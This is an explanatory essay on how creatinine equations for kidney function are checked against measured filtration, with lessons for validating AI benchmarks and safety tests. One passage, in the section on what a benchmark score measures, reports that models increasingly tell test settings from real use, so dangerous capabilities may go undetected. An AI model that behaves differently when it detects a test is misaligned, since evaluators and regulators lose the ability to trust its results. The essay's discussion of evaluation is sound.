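# What Creatinine Estimates of Kidney Function Suggest for Validating AI Benchmarks and Safety Tests

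## The quantity, the reference measure and the proxy

Glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. It is the standard index of how well the kidneys work, but doctors rarely measure it directly. They usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Drug trials also use changes in that estimate to predict what will happen to patients years later. Creatinine is a proxy, meaning a cheap or early measure used in place of the quantity or outcome of interest.

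People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on proxies. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can produce a score within hours. It takes much longer to find out whether a model will write working software for a particular firm or help someone cause harm. Kidney researchers have spent decades checking their proxy against more expensive measurements and against what happens to patients, and their experience can help anyone deciding how far to trust a test score.

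### Measuring filtration

Each kidney contains roughly a million filters called glomeruli. Blood pressure pushes water and small dissolved molecules through their walls, while blood cells and most proteins stay behind. Tubules downstream take back nearly all the water and the salts the body needs, and the rest leaves as urine. A healthy young adult filters around 100 to 120 millilitres a minute, which laboratories scale to a standard body surface of 1.73 m² to compare people of different sizes. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when this rate stays below 60 for three months or more. Below about 15, a patient is approaching dialysis or a transplant.

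No instrument reads this flow directly. Instead, clinicians inject a marker that leaves the body through the glomeruli and follow its departure. Inulin, a carbohydrate from plant roots, comes close to the ideal. According to *Assessing Renal Function for Kidney Donation. How Low Is Too Low?*, the body does not metabolise inulin and the tubules neither reabsorb nor secrete it, so whatever the glomeruli filter turns up in the urine. The amount filtered each minute is GFR times the concentration in plasma (P). The amount leaving each minute is the concentration in urine (U) times the urine flow (V). Since the two amounts are equal:

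GFR = (U × V) / P

If plasma holds 0.2 mg of inulin per millilitre and 20 mg leaves in the urine every minute, the kidneys filter 100 mL of plasma a minute.

The procedure is difficult, although the arithmetic is easy. *Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment in Children* describes the classic version, in which staff give a first dose, run a steady infusion for two to three hours to hold the plasma level constant, and then collect urine for 10 to 20 minutes. Many centres now use iohexol, an X-ray contrast agent, and do not collect urine. They inject it once, plot its falling concentration in the blood, and divide the dose by the area under the curve. One protocol in *The error of estimated GFR in predialysis care* requires seven blood samples between two and eight hours after the injection. The full reference version takes ten hours and 16 samples, and *GFR measurement in patients with CKD*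 describes it as nearly unworkable in daily practice. Patients with better kidney function need only five samples over four hours.

These procedures produce measured GFR, the reference measure researchers use to check cheaper estimates. Measured GFR is itself inexact, though it is commonly called the "gold standard". Repeated inulin measurements in the same person vary by about 7%. *Accuracy-Based Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment by Plasma Iohexol Clearance* notes that iothalamate, another marker, gives results 10–15% higher than iohexol, and that nobody can measure a person's "true" GFR directly. An estimate may therefore disagree with the reference measure partly because the reference measure is wrong.

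Creatinine requires no injection or waiting because the body makes it. Muscle produces it at a fairly steady rate, the kidneys remove it, and its level in the blood settles where removal matches production, so one blood sample is enough. If filtration halves and production stays the same, the level roughly doubles. *Development and Validation of an Accurate Creatinine-Based Equation* points out that an ideal natural marker would be produced at a constant rate and handled by the kidney as cleanly as a good injected one. Creatinine meets neither condition. A muscular young man and a frail old woman can have the same creatinine level but very different filtration, so the equations that convert creatinine into an estimated GFR (eGFR) also use age and sex.

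### What a benchmark score measures

Benchmarks became standard in AI because in the late 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, needed to judge whether the projects it funded were making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that the agency adopted shared data, concrete problems and scoring on examples that the builders had not seen. The paper lists four parts of a typical benchmark: a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, an early example, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. Current methods get about 99.87% right.

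Such a score supports only a narrow conclusion by itself. If the model did not train on the test items, and there are enough items drawn independently from one population, the score estimates how the model would do on further items from that population. Any broader conclusion needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, justify an inference I.

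People usually want a benchmark result for what they can infer from it. A firm that buys a coding model wants working changes to its own software, not solutions to benchmark problems that somebody has already solved. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that answers 15 of 20 mathematical olympiad problems correctly. That result is reasonable evidence that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning, which includes a good deal that olympiad problems leave out. The paper also cites Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk. A model can therefore be misclassified if a benchmark fails to detect that risk.

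The comparison with kidneys is already somewhat weak here, because coding ability has no unit or agreed boundary. GFR has a unit, and two laboratories that get different numbers still agree on what they were trying to measure. The costly measurement used to check a score might be expert grading of real work or a trial with human users, and for some safety properties there may be no suitable measurement. Unlike kidneys, AI models can also recognise a test and respond to it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

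### Three claims that a proxy can support

People who call a proxy "valid" may have any of the following claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Kidney example | AI example | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy estimates a present quantity | Today's creatinine gives today's GFR, within some margin | A coding score gives a model's present coding ability | The reference measure, on the same patients or models at the same time |
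| The proxy tracks change in that quantity | A fall in eGFR over a year reflects a similar fall in GFR | A higher score for a new version reflects a real gain in ability | The reference measure, repeated over time |
| An effect on the proxy predicts an effect on an outcome | A drug that slows the decline in GFR will prevent kidney failure | A training change that raises a safety score will reduce harm | Trials of many treatments or changes that record both effects |

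A proxy that passes the early tests in the table may still fail the last one, as the history of bardoxolone methyl, a drug for diabetic kidney disease, shows.

Researchers first noticed that bardoxolone methyl raised eGFR in cancer patients. Since eGFR is calculated from creatinine, the drug might have changed how the body handles creatinine without changing filtration. To rule this out, the Japanese company Kyowa Kirin ran a placebo-controlled trial, TSUBAKI, that measured GFR with inulin. *Bardoxolone methyl* (Kanda and Yamawaki, 2020) reports the interim result for 40 patients after 16 weeks. Measured GFR rose by 5.95 mL/min/1.73 m² on the drug and fell by 0.69 on placebo, which showed that filtration had increased, as the creatinine estimates had indicated. The sample was small and Kanda and Yamawaki both worked for the company, but the inulin measurement did not depend on creatinine.

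A larger trial, AYAME, then followed 507 patients on the drug and 506 on placebo. Its primary endpoint was the time until a patient either lost at least 30% of baseline eGFR or reached end-stage kidney disease, essentially dialysis, a transplant or almost no remaining filtration. Medicom (2023), a medical conference publisher, reports that 30.2% of patients on the drug reached that endpoint, against 45.3% on placebo, with a hazard ratio of 0.56. This was a large success by the proxy, but Kyowa Kirin (2023) announced that the time to end-stage disease alone did not differ between the groups, and it stopped developing the drug for this use.

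The estimate was right about filtration, but the benefit it seemed to indicate did not appear. The company's announcement gives no count of end-stage cases, and if there were few, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The inulin measurements also came from different patients over a much shorter period. Even so, a hazard ratio of 0.56 on the proxy had given reason to hope for much more than no visible difference.

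*Guidelines for clinical evaluation of chronic kidney disease in early stages* still found an association, in Japanese patient databases, between the slope of eGFR over time and the risk of end-stage disease. Because this association comes from comparing different patients, it does not by itself show whether a patient whose filtration is raised by a drug will have the same prospects as one whose filtration holds up because the disease is mild.

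### Two traditions of validation

In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out to agree on terms for this problem, which the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group published in the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). It defines a surrogate endpoint as one that trials use as "a substitute for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions, or survives". Researchers expect the surrogate to predict a treatment's benefit or harm, based on other scientific evidence.

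A surrogate endpoint's regulatory status depends on how strong the evidence for it is. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical data showing that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific clinical benefit. It can support approval of a drug without a further trial of the benefit itself. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but not enough clinical data. It can support accelerated approval, after which regulators have required companies to run confirmatory trials. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation.

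The same resource, by the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, separates other uses of biomarkers. It lists GFR as a diagnostic biomarker for chronic kidney disease and creatinine as a safety biomarker for drugs that may damage the kidneys. Another category is monitoring biomarkers, which doctors measure repeatedly to follow a condition. Diagnosis, monitoring and surrogacy correspond loosely to the three claims in the table. Approval of a biomarker for one use does not carry over to another.

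The distinction matters because correlation can mislead even about the direction of an effect. The Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) describes a trial, presented by the biostatistician Thomas Fleming, in patients with end-stage kidney disease. In both arms of the trial, every 10-point increase in hematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells occupy) was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. A high dose of the drug Epogen raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose did. Based on the correlation, deaths should have fallen by at least a quarter, but they rose by 30%. Fleming attributed the rise to effects of the drug outside the pathway that hematocrit reflects, probably including blood clots.

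Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they infer it from answers to test questions. They call the unobservable quality a construct, and construct validity concerns whether a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. In the version that Salaudeen and colleagues adapt for AI, an evaluator who uses olympiad problems to measure reasoning asks whether they cover all the components of reasoning and nothing else. Scores should also agree with other measures of the same construct and separate it from constructs that ought to be distinct. Criterion validity is more concrete and concerns whether scores correlate with an accepted standard or predict a later result.

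There is some disagreement about whether validity belongs to a test or to a particular interpretation of its scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the first view the correspondence account, under which a test is valid if, for example, the underlying attribute causes the scores. They prefer the second, argument-based account. Under it, the user states the intended inference, sets out the conditions that would make it sound, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. This resembles the FDA and NIH practice of judging a biomarker for a stated context of use.

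The two traditions nonetheless ask different questions. Psychologists mainly ask what a score means, which is the hard part when the quantity is as loosely defined as reasoning. Trial statisticians mostly take the proxy's meaning as settled and ask whether a treatment that changes the proxy will also change the outcome. Predictive validity resembles this second question, but it usually concerns whether people with higher scores later do better. Hematocrit would have passed that test, but passing it doesn't show that a treatment that raises hematocrit will improve outcomes.

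Most published work on the validity of AI evaluation seems to follow the psychologists, though nobody appears to have counted. Salaudeen and colleagues cite many earlier papers on measurement and validity, including work by Jacobs and Wallach and by Blodgett and colleagues. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the same ideas to image recognition, weather forecasting and the prediction of life events.

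Work that draws on trials is newer, and there is less of it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by reanalysing a study in which language models working alone from complete case descriptions identified the medical condition 95% of the time. Members of the public who used the models for help identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without a model. Patient-written questions account for 12 points of the drop and back-and-forth conversation for 19, and a better benchmark could capture both. The remaining 30 points or so depend on what people do with the answers, which Raman and colleagues argue no benchmark can settle without data on human behaviour. However, the reanalysis compares two levels of performance, so it doesn't show whether a model that scored higher would have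 helped people more.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the statistics of surrogate endpoints to that kind of question. Schultzberg works at Spotify and studies changes to AI products, such as a new prompt or a different model, treating each change as the equivalent of a trial in medicine. He observes that validating a test suite usually means showing that an automated judge agrees with people about single outputs, or that a benchmark ranks models as people would. But a team deciding whether to release a change needs to know if past changes that raised the test score also improved results for users.

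## How a creatinine equation is fitted to measured filtration

A short equation links the creatinine level in the blood to the rate at which the kidneys clear it. Let P be the milligrams of creatinine that muscle produces each minute (not the plasma concentration of the inulin formula). The kidneys clear K millilitres of plasma each minute, and if every millilitre contains C milligrams, they remove K × C milligrams a minute. Once the level has settled, in the steady state, removal equals production:

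P = K × C, and therefore C = P / K

The relation does not hold while kidney function is changing quickly, because the concentration needs time to settle.

Consider a person who makes 1 mg of creatinine a minute. Laboratories report the result in milligrams per decilitre (100 mL), which gives these values:

| Clearance K (mL/min) | 120 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine C (mg/dL) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 5.00 |

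When clearance falls by a third, from 120 to 80 mL/min, creatinine rises by only 0.42 mg/dL. A fall from 40 to 20 mL/min is half as large but raises creatinine by 2.5 mg/dL. Losing 1 mL/min adds about 0.007 mg/dL near the top of the range and 0.25 mg/dL near the bottom, about 36 times as much.

The early rise from 0.83 to 1.25 is a 50% increase, but it is hard to see because healthy people differ from one another by similar amounts. *Comparison between Cystatin C- and Creatinine-Based Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* gives the median creatinine in healthy populations as 0.70 mg/dL for women and 0.90 for men. A woman who starts at 0.70 and loses a third of her clearance ends up at 1.05, which would be unremarkable in a muscular man. A doctor without an earlier result for her may not suspect a loss.

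The tubules make early loss still harder to detect. They secrete some creatinine into the urine, so K is somewhat larger than GFR. *Kidney function estimation equations* (Khader, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) notes that secretion increases as GFR falls, which can keep blood creatinine within the normal range until about half of filtration is gone. *Clinical factors associated with biased estimation of glomerular filtration rate* (Lahens, Vidal-Petiot and colleagues, 2026) reports that measured creatinine clearance averaged 75 mL/min/1.73 m² and measured GFR averaged 59 in 3,838 patients at a Paris hospital.

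### From clearance to regression

If doctors knew how much creatinine a patient produced, they could solve the steady-state relation for K. A 24-hour urine collection provides that figure in principle, but the result still includes secretion, and in practice a good equation estimates GFR better. Researchers therefore measure GFR and creatinine in a large group of people and use regression to find the formula that comes closest to measured GFR on average, a process called calibration. According to Khader and colleagues, the first such formula dates from 1957, and researchers have since published more than 50.

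Donald Cockcroft and Henry Gault published one of the best known in 1976:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for women

Age is in years and weight in kilograms. The Tufts Medicine page *estimating equations* gives the sample as 249 men, so the factor for women came from an assumption about their muscle mass. The formula predicts creatinine clearance, not measured GFR, so even a perfect prediction would include the creatinine that the tubules secrete.

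The next widely used equation came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) Study, a trial of protein restriction and blood pressure control. In 1999 its researchers fitted creatinine and five other variables to the measured GFR of 1,628 patients. A year later they reduced the formula to creatinine, age, sex and race. It worked well in people like those patients, but it underestimated GFR above about 60. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* (Provenzano, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the underestimate to the sample, which included only people with overt kidney disease.

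A US research group, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), set out to correct this in 2009. It pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, some with kidney disease and some without, whose GFR ranged from 2 to 190. All had their GFR measured by urinary clearance of iothalamate. The group developed candidate equations on 5,504 randomly chosen participants, did a first check on the other 2,750, and then combined the two sets to settle the final coefficients. For the main test it used 3,896 people from 16 other studies.

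The regression used logarithms. In the steady state, log K = log P − log C, so if production were the same in everyone, a plot of log clearance against log creatinine would be a straight line with a slope of −1. In the data, the line bent at a creatinine level of 0.7 mg/dL in women and 0.9 in men, with a slope of about −1.2 above the bend and a much flatter slope below it. The group also tried adding weight, diabetes and previous transplants, but these did not improve the results enough to justify a more complicated formula.

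In the 3,896 people held back for the main test, the MDRD equation underestimated GFR by a median of 5.5 mL/min/1.73 m² and the new one by 2.5. Among those with estimates of 60 or more, the median underestimate fell from 10.6 to 3.5. When the group applied both equations to the same national health survey data, the new one put the share of US adults with chronic kidney disease at 11.5% rather than 13.1%, a difference of about 3 million people.

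In 2021 the group refitted the equation to the same 8,254 people without the term for race. NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, gives the result:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

Scr is serum creatinine in mg/dL, and κ is the level at which the curve bends, 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The "min" term takes the smaller of Scr/κ and 1, and the "max" term takes the larger, so one of them always equals 1 and has no effect. The exponent is α below the bend (−0.241 for women and −0.302 for men) and −1.200 above it for both.

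For a man of 60 with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, the steps are:

- Scr/κ = 1.5 / 0.9 = 1.667. This is above 1, so the "min" term equals 1.
- 1.667^−1.200 = 0.542
- 0.9938^60 = 0.689
- eGFR = 142 × 0.542 × 0.689 = 53 mL/min/1.73 m²

A woman of the same age with the same creatinine gets an estimate of about 40, and a man of 30 gets 64. Age and sex enter the formula as stand-ins for muscle mass. An older person usually has less muscle and produces less creatinine, so if the blood level is still 1.5, the kidneys must be clearing less. The same reasoning applies to women, who have less muscle than men on average. At this creatinine level, the lower κ for women reduces the estimate by about a quarter, even after the factor of 1.012 raises it slightly.

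These stand-ins are crude. Lahens and colleagues note that measured GFR and demographic variables together usually explain only about two-thirds of the variation in blood levels of creatinine and similar markers. The rest comes from other differences between people and from measurement error, which an equation that adjusts only for age and sex cannot correct.

The exponents also show how a fitted equation departs from the steady-state relation. If creatinine doubles from 1.5 to 3.0, clearance halves under that relation, while the equation's estimate falls to 44% of its earlier value. Secretion probably explains part of this difference, because it makes up a larger share of creatinine removal when filtration is low. Below the bend, a man with a creatinine of 0.6 gets an estimate only 13% higher than a man of the same age with 0.9, compared with 50% higher under the steady-state relation. Much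 of the variation in creatinine among healthy people reflects muscle rather than filtration, so the regression gives differences in this range little weight. The equation estimates the average GFR of people who share a creatinine level, age and sex.

European researchers used a different design for the European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC) equation, also published in 2021. They divide a patient's creatinine by Q, the median in healthy people of the same sex, so that a ratio of 1 means a typical healthy level. For adults over 40 with a ratio of at least 1, the formula is:

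eGFR = 107.3 × (Scr/Q)^−1.132 × 0.990^(age − 40)

The exponent changes to −0.322 when the ratio is below 1, and the age term applies only after 40. According to *Estimating Renal Function Following Lung Transplantation*, the consortium used 11,251 people for development and internal checks and another 8,378 for external validation. For the 60-year-old man, this equation gives about 49, compared with 53 from the CKD-EPI equation. Both figures are calculated correctly, and they differ because the two groups fitted different formulas to different people.

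### Bias, precision and P30

Researchers describe the error of an equation in three main ways. Bias is the median difference between the estimates and the measured values, and indicates whether the equation tends to be too high or too low. Precision concerns the spread of those differences, usually given as the interquartile range, the width of the middle half. P30 is the percentage of estimates that fall within 30% of measured GFR. Five invented patients are enough to show the calculation:

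| Patient | Measured GFR | eGFR | Difference | Error | Within 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 92 | −8 | −8% | Yes |
| B | 80 | 88 | +8 | +10% | Yes |
| C | 60 | 63 | +3 | +5% | Yes |
| D | 40 | 54 | +14 | +35% | No |
| E | 25 | 29 | +4 | +16% | Yes |

In order, the differences are −8, +3, +4, +8 and +14. The median is +4, so the equation overestimates by 4. The middle half runs from +3 to +8, an interquartile range of 5. Four of the five estimates are within 30% of measured filtration, so the P30 is 80%.

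In the 2009 validation data, the equation was more precise in people with worse kidney function but had a lower P30 for them. The interquartile range was 11 mL/min/1.73 m² for people with estimates below 60 and 24 for those above, while P30 was 80% and 88%, respectively. P30 was lower below 60 because an error of a given size is a larger percentage of a smaller number. For example, an estimate of 129 is within 30% of a measured GFR of 100, but an estimate of 33 is more than 30% above a measured GFR of 25.

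Kidney specialists consider a P30 of 80 to 90% acceptable for many purposes and prefer 90% or more. In the 2009 validation data, the MDRD equation had a P30 of 81% and the CKD-EPI equation 84%. The 2021 version of CKD-EPI had a P30 of about 87% in a newer set of 4,050 people, and adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, raised this to about 91%. *Validation of the EKFC equation for glomerular filtration rate estimation* found a P30 of 80% for the EKFC equation in Chinese patients with chronic kidney disease. *Implementing Kidney Disease* compared five equations with 4,144 measured values and found that EKFC had the highest P30 in adults, but that every equation's accuracy was less than ideal and declined in more advanced disease.

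A recent study compared four creatinine equations in the same Paris patients. The errors below are estimated minus measured GFR, in mL/min/1.73 m².

| Equation | People used to fit it | Median error in Paris | Middle half of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD | 1,628 | +2 | −5 to +10 |
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 8,254 | +5 | −2 to +14 |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | The same 8,254 | +6 | −1 to +15 |
| EKFC | 11,251, including internal checks | +4 | −3 to +11 |

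The oldest equation had the smallest bias, possibly because over half of these patients had a measured GFR below 60, as did most of the people it was fitted to. Lahens and colleagues report that a quarter of the 2021 equation's estimates were at least 29% too high, so its P30 in Paris was at most slightly above 75%. GFR was difficult to estimate in this group, since more than a third had received a kidney transplant and doctors had referred some patients because they doubted the estimate.

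### What the figures mean for one patient

With a P30 of 85%, about one estimate in seven is wrong by more than 30%, and the other six may still be wrong by up to 30%. NIDDK's *Factors Affecting eGFR Accuracy* gives the example of a person whose measured GFR is 55. Even with a P30 of 90%, the estimate has a one-in-ten chance of falling outside the range from 38.5 to 71.5. That range runs from clearly reduced function to a value that would not count as kidney disease without other signs of damage.

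A doctor, by contrast, knows the estimate but not the measured value. The man of 60 has an estimate of 53, which is within 30% of any measured GFR from about 41 to 76. In *Quantifying Individual-Level Inaccuracy in Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation*, Shafi, Zhu and colleagues (2022) compared estimated with measured GFR in 3,223 people from four US community studies. Across the whole group, the creatinine estimates were almost unbiased, with a median difference of 0.6. But among people with an estimate of 60, half had a measured GFR between 52 and 67, and 95% had one between 36 and 87.

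Doctors define one stage of kidney disease as a GFR from 45 to 59. Shafi and colleagues found that fewer than half of the people whose estimates fell in that range had a measured GFR within it, while 36% had one above 60 and 20% had one below 45. Provenzano and colleagues report a similar problem in more advanced disease, where about a quarter of people with an estimate below 15, a level at which doctors consider dialysis, had a measured GFR of 15 to 29.

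An equation can be good enough to compare groups or estimate how common kidney disease is, and still be a poor basis for a decision about one person near a threshold. If the bias is small, individual errors largely cancel in a group average, but they do not cancel for a single patient. A larger validation study would describe these errors more precisely without reducing them.

### Error in measured GFR

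Some of this disagreement comes from the reference measure. GFR itself varies from day to day, and every procedure for measuring it adds some error. *The eGFR-C study* cites estimates of biological variation between 5.5% and 11.6% (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean), though most came from studies not designed to measure it. *Blood pressure and age-related GFR decline in the general population* reports less variation. In that Norwegian study, 87 people had a repeat iohexol measurement, typically about five weeks after the first, and the variation within a person averaged 4.2%.

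Random error of this kind makes a proxy look worse than it is. If the errors in the estimate and in the reference are independent, their variances add:

(observed disagreement)² = (error of the estimate)² + (error of the reference)²

Suppose an equation has no bias, its percentage errors follow a bell curve, and its P30 is 85%. The differences between its estimates and the reference measurements then have a standard deviation of about 21%. If the reference has an error of 8%, the estimate's own error is √(21² − 8²), or about 19%, and its P30 against a perfect reference would be 88%. With a reference error of 11.6%, at the top of the published range, it would be about 92%. An imperfect reference can therefore lower P30 by several points, but most of the disagreement still comes from the estimate.

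The same arithmetic applies to an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs in place of a person. If evaluators compare its scores with those of a single human grader, the grader's inconsistency makes the judge look less accurate. Evaluators can reduce this effect by averaging several graders' scores, much as the Paris hospital averaged six clearance periods for each patient. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the judge and the graders both give too much credit to long answers, their agreement will make the judge look better than it is.

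Regression on a large sample averages out random error in measured GFR, but systematic error passes into the equation. If a marker gives consistently high values, an equation fitted to it will too. The CKD-EPI group fitted its creatinine equations to iothalamate clearance, which gives higher values than iohexol. An equation that fitted one marker perfectly would therefore appear biased when checked against the other. In the 2021 validation study, adjusting for differences between measurement methods removed or reversed the small biases of the 2009 equation.

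Provenzano and colleagues cite a review of 83 studies that compared markers with inulin and found urinary iothalamate and plasma iohexol among the most accurate. Even a single laboratory's method can drift over the years, and that drift can be mistaken for a change in people's kidneys. To correct for this, the Norwegian researchers thawed and reanalysed a sample of their old blood specimens, found a mean difference of 2.28 mL/min/1.73 m², and added that amount to all the earlier measurements.

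### Standardising the creatinine test

A shared equation also requires laboratories to get the same creatinine result from the same sample, and for decades they did not. Many laboratories use the Jaffe method, in which creatinine reacts with picrate to produce a colour. Glucose, bilirubin, protein and some antibiotics interfere with the reaction, and Khader and colleagues report that the method tends to overestimate creatinine by 15 to 25%. Enzymatic tests are more specific but more expensive. If a test reads 20% too high, the man whose true creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL gets a result of 1.8, and his eGFR falls from 53 to 43, which moves him into a worse stage.

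To remedy this, manufacturers now calibrate their tests against common reference materials, whose creatinine content is measured by isotope dilution mass spectrometry. This method is very accurate but too laborious for routine use. The National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* specifies creatinine results traceable to such materials, certified by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The CKD-EPI group pooled only studies whose creatinine values it could convert to this standard. Otherwise the regression would have mixed differences between laboratories with differences between patients.

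Researchers later adjusted the MDRD equation for the standardised creatinine test by reducing its leading constant from 186 to 175. Tufts Medicine notes that the standardised test gives results 5% lower than the original one. Because the equation's creatinine exponent is −1.154, the lower results would have increased every estimate by a factor of 0.95^−1.154, or about 1.06. The Cockcroft-Gault formula received no such correction, and Khader and colleagues estimate that it overstates kidney function by 10 to 40% when doctors use it with current tests. NIDDK points out that measured GFR, the more expensive procedure used to check creatinine estimates, still has no equivalent standard.

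The AI counterpart of a standard assay is a fixed test set-up, with the same prompts, the same tools and the same limit on computation per task. A model that can run its code before answering will usually solve more programming problems than the same model without that option. If two developers report scores from different set-ups, the gap may reflect the set-ups more than the models, just as two creatinine results may differ because only one laboratory used the Jaffe method.

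The parallel is incomplete, because a blood sample contains a definite amount of creatinine and mass spectrometry can establish that a Jaffe result is 20% too high, whereas there is no true value against which to check a prompt or compute budget. Evaluators can make scores comparable by agreeing on a set-up, but a firm whose staff will give the model other tools or more time would still need results from those conditions.

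## Lag, ceilings and the tracking of change

The creatinine equations assume a steady state. When filtration falls suddenly, as it can during severe infection, creatinine builds up and takes days to reach the level that matches the new rate. Until then, a GFR estimated from a single reading is too high.

### Why creatinine lags

Creatinine spreads through the body's water, which has a typical volume of about 42 litres. Call this volume V. Each minute muscle adds P milligrams and the kidneys remove K × C, and the difference changes the concentration:

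dC/dt = (P − K × C) / V

In the steady state the left side is zero, which gives C = P / K as before. If K drops at once to a new value while P and V stay the same, the solution is:

C(t) = P/K + (C₀ − P/K) × e^(−Kt/V)

C₀ is the creatinine level at the moment of the drop, and P/K is the level it eventually reaches. *The description of a method for accurately estimating creatinine clearance* (Mellas, 2016) uses this solution to simulate patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

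If a man produces 1 mg of creatinine a minute and his clearance falls instantly from 100 to 10 mL/min, his blood creatinine will rise from 1 mg/dL and settle at 10 mg/dL. K/V is 10/42,000 per minute, or 1/70 per hour, so his creatinine after t hours is 10 − 9 × e^(−t/70) mg/dL.

| Hours after the fall | 0 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 72 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
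| Clearance by the steady-state formula (mL/min) | 100 | 57 | 41 | 28 | 18 | 15 | 11 |

His true clearance is 10 throughout. After six hours the steady-state formula gives 57, which suggests a moderate loss, although he has lost nine-tenths of his kidney function. After a day it still gives 28, nearly three times the true value.

Creatinine reflects a full recovery much sooner than a severe loss, because the delay depends on clearance. Creatinine covers half the distance to its new level in about 49 hours when clearance is 10 mL/min, but in about five hours when clearance is 100 mL/min. If this man's creatinine had reached 10 mg/dL and his kidneys then recovered completely, it would fall to 1.3 mg/dL within a day.

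### Correcting for the rate of rise

Because the lag follows a known equation, doctors can partly correct for it. Solving the equation for K gives:

K = (P − V × dC/dt) / C

Chen and Chiaramonte call the result the kinetic GFR (*In creatinine kinetics, the glomerular filtration rate always moves the serum creatinine*, 2021). Calculating it requires two creatinine readings and the time between them. Between 6 and 24 hours, the man's creatinine rises by 1.87 mg/dL. Across 42 litres, that means he retains about 786 mg over 1,080 minutes, or 0.73 mg a minute. He produces 1 mg a minute, so his kidneys must be removing 0.27 mg a minute. Dividing this by the average concentration over the period, 0.0268 mg/mL, gives a clearance of 10 mL/min, which is correct.

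The calculation works this well because the example supplies exact values for P and V, which doctors at the bedside have to guess. Chen and Chiaramonte note that critical illness can reduce creatinine production, and that in most patients nobody knows how production changes over time. If the man's production had fallen to 0.8 mg a minute and his doctor still assumed 1, the same method would give a kinetic GFR of about 19. Intravenous fluid also dilutes creatinine. If he gained a net six litres over the first day, his 24-hour reading would be 3.2 instead of 3.6. A fuller version of the equation allows for this, but it needs an accurate record of fluid in and out.

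Creatinine can even rise while kidney function improves. Suppose the man's clearance doubles from 10 to 20 mL/min after 24 hours. His kidneys now remove 0.72 mg of creatinine a minute, which is still less than he produces, so his creatinine keeps rising. Chen and Chiaramonte describe this as a temporary phase of recovery.

Mellas considers V and the rate of rise too hard to measure routinely, and proposes collecting urine for a few hours instead. If E is the amount of creatinine the patient excretes each minute, multiplying the steady-state estimate by E/P gives the true clearance. For the man at 24 hours, that is 28 × 0.36, or 10. In 96 simulated measurements, about 91% of the results fell within 30% of the true value. This is a weak test because the simulated patients followed the equation the method is based on. Mellas also used the method on 366 hospital patients, but checked it mainly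 against how their creatinine later changed and whether they needed dialysis, without measuring GFR independently. The method still requires an estimate of P, and overestimates of P were a main cause of its wrong predictions.

### Slow change over three years

In chronic kidney disease, filtration usually falls over years, so creatinine has time to settle and the lag hardly matters. But a change in eGFR may still not match the change in measured GFR. If a muscular man's eGFR is always 10 too low, the error cancels when a doctor subtracts one of his estimates from another. Errors that vary with GFR, or that change as the patient ages or loses muscle, do not cancel. Comparing eGFR with measured GFR only once per patient does not show which kind of error is present.

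Scandrett, Sitch and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes in eGFR track changes in measured GFR in *Accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation based on creatinine and cystatin C*. They recruited 1,229 adults with an eGFR of 30 to 59 at six English centres, and measured GFR by iohexol clearance at the start and again after three years. Both measurements were available for 875 people. The researchers calculated each person's yearly change in measured GFR and in eGFR, and counted the two as agreeing if they differed by less than 3 mL/min/1.73 m² a year.

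| Equation | Yearly change agrees | Progression detected (of 139) | False alarms (of 736) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2009, creatinine | 73.1% | 75 | 63 |
| CKD-EPI 2021, creatinine | 72.6% | 71 | 70 |
| EKFC, creatinine | 76.5% | 69 | 63 |
| CKD-EPI, creatinine and cystatin C | 78.6% | 72 | 67 |
| EKFC, creatinine and cystatin C | 80.2% | 69 | 44 |

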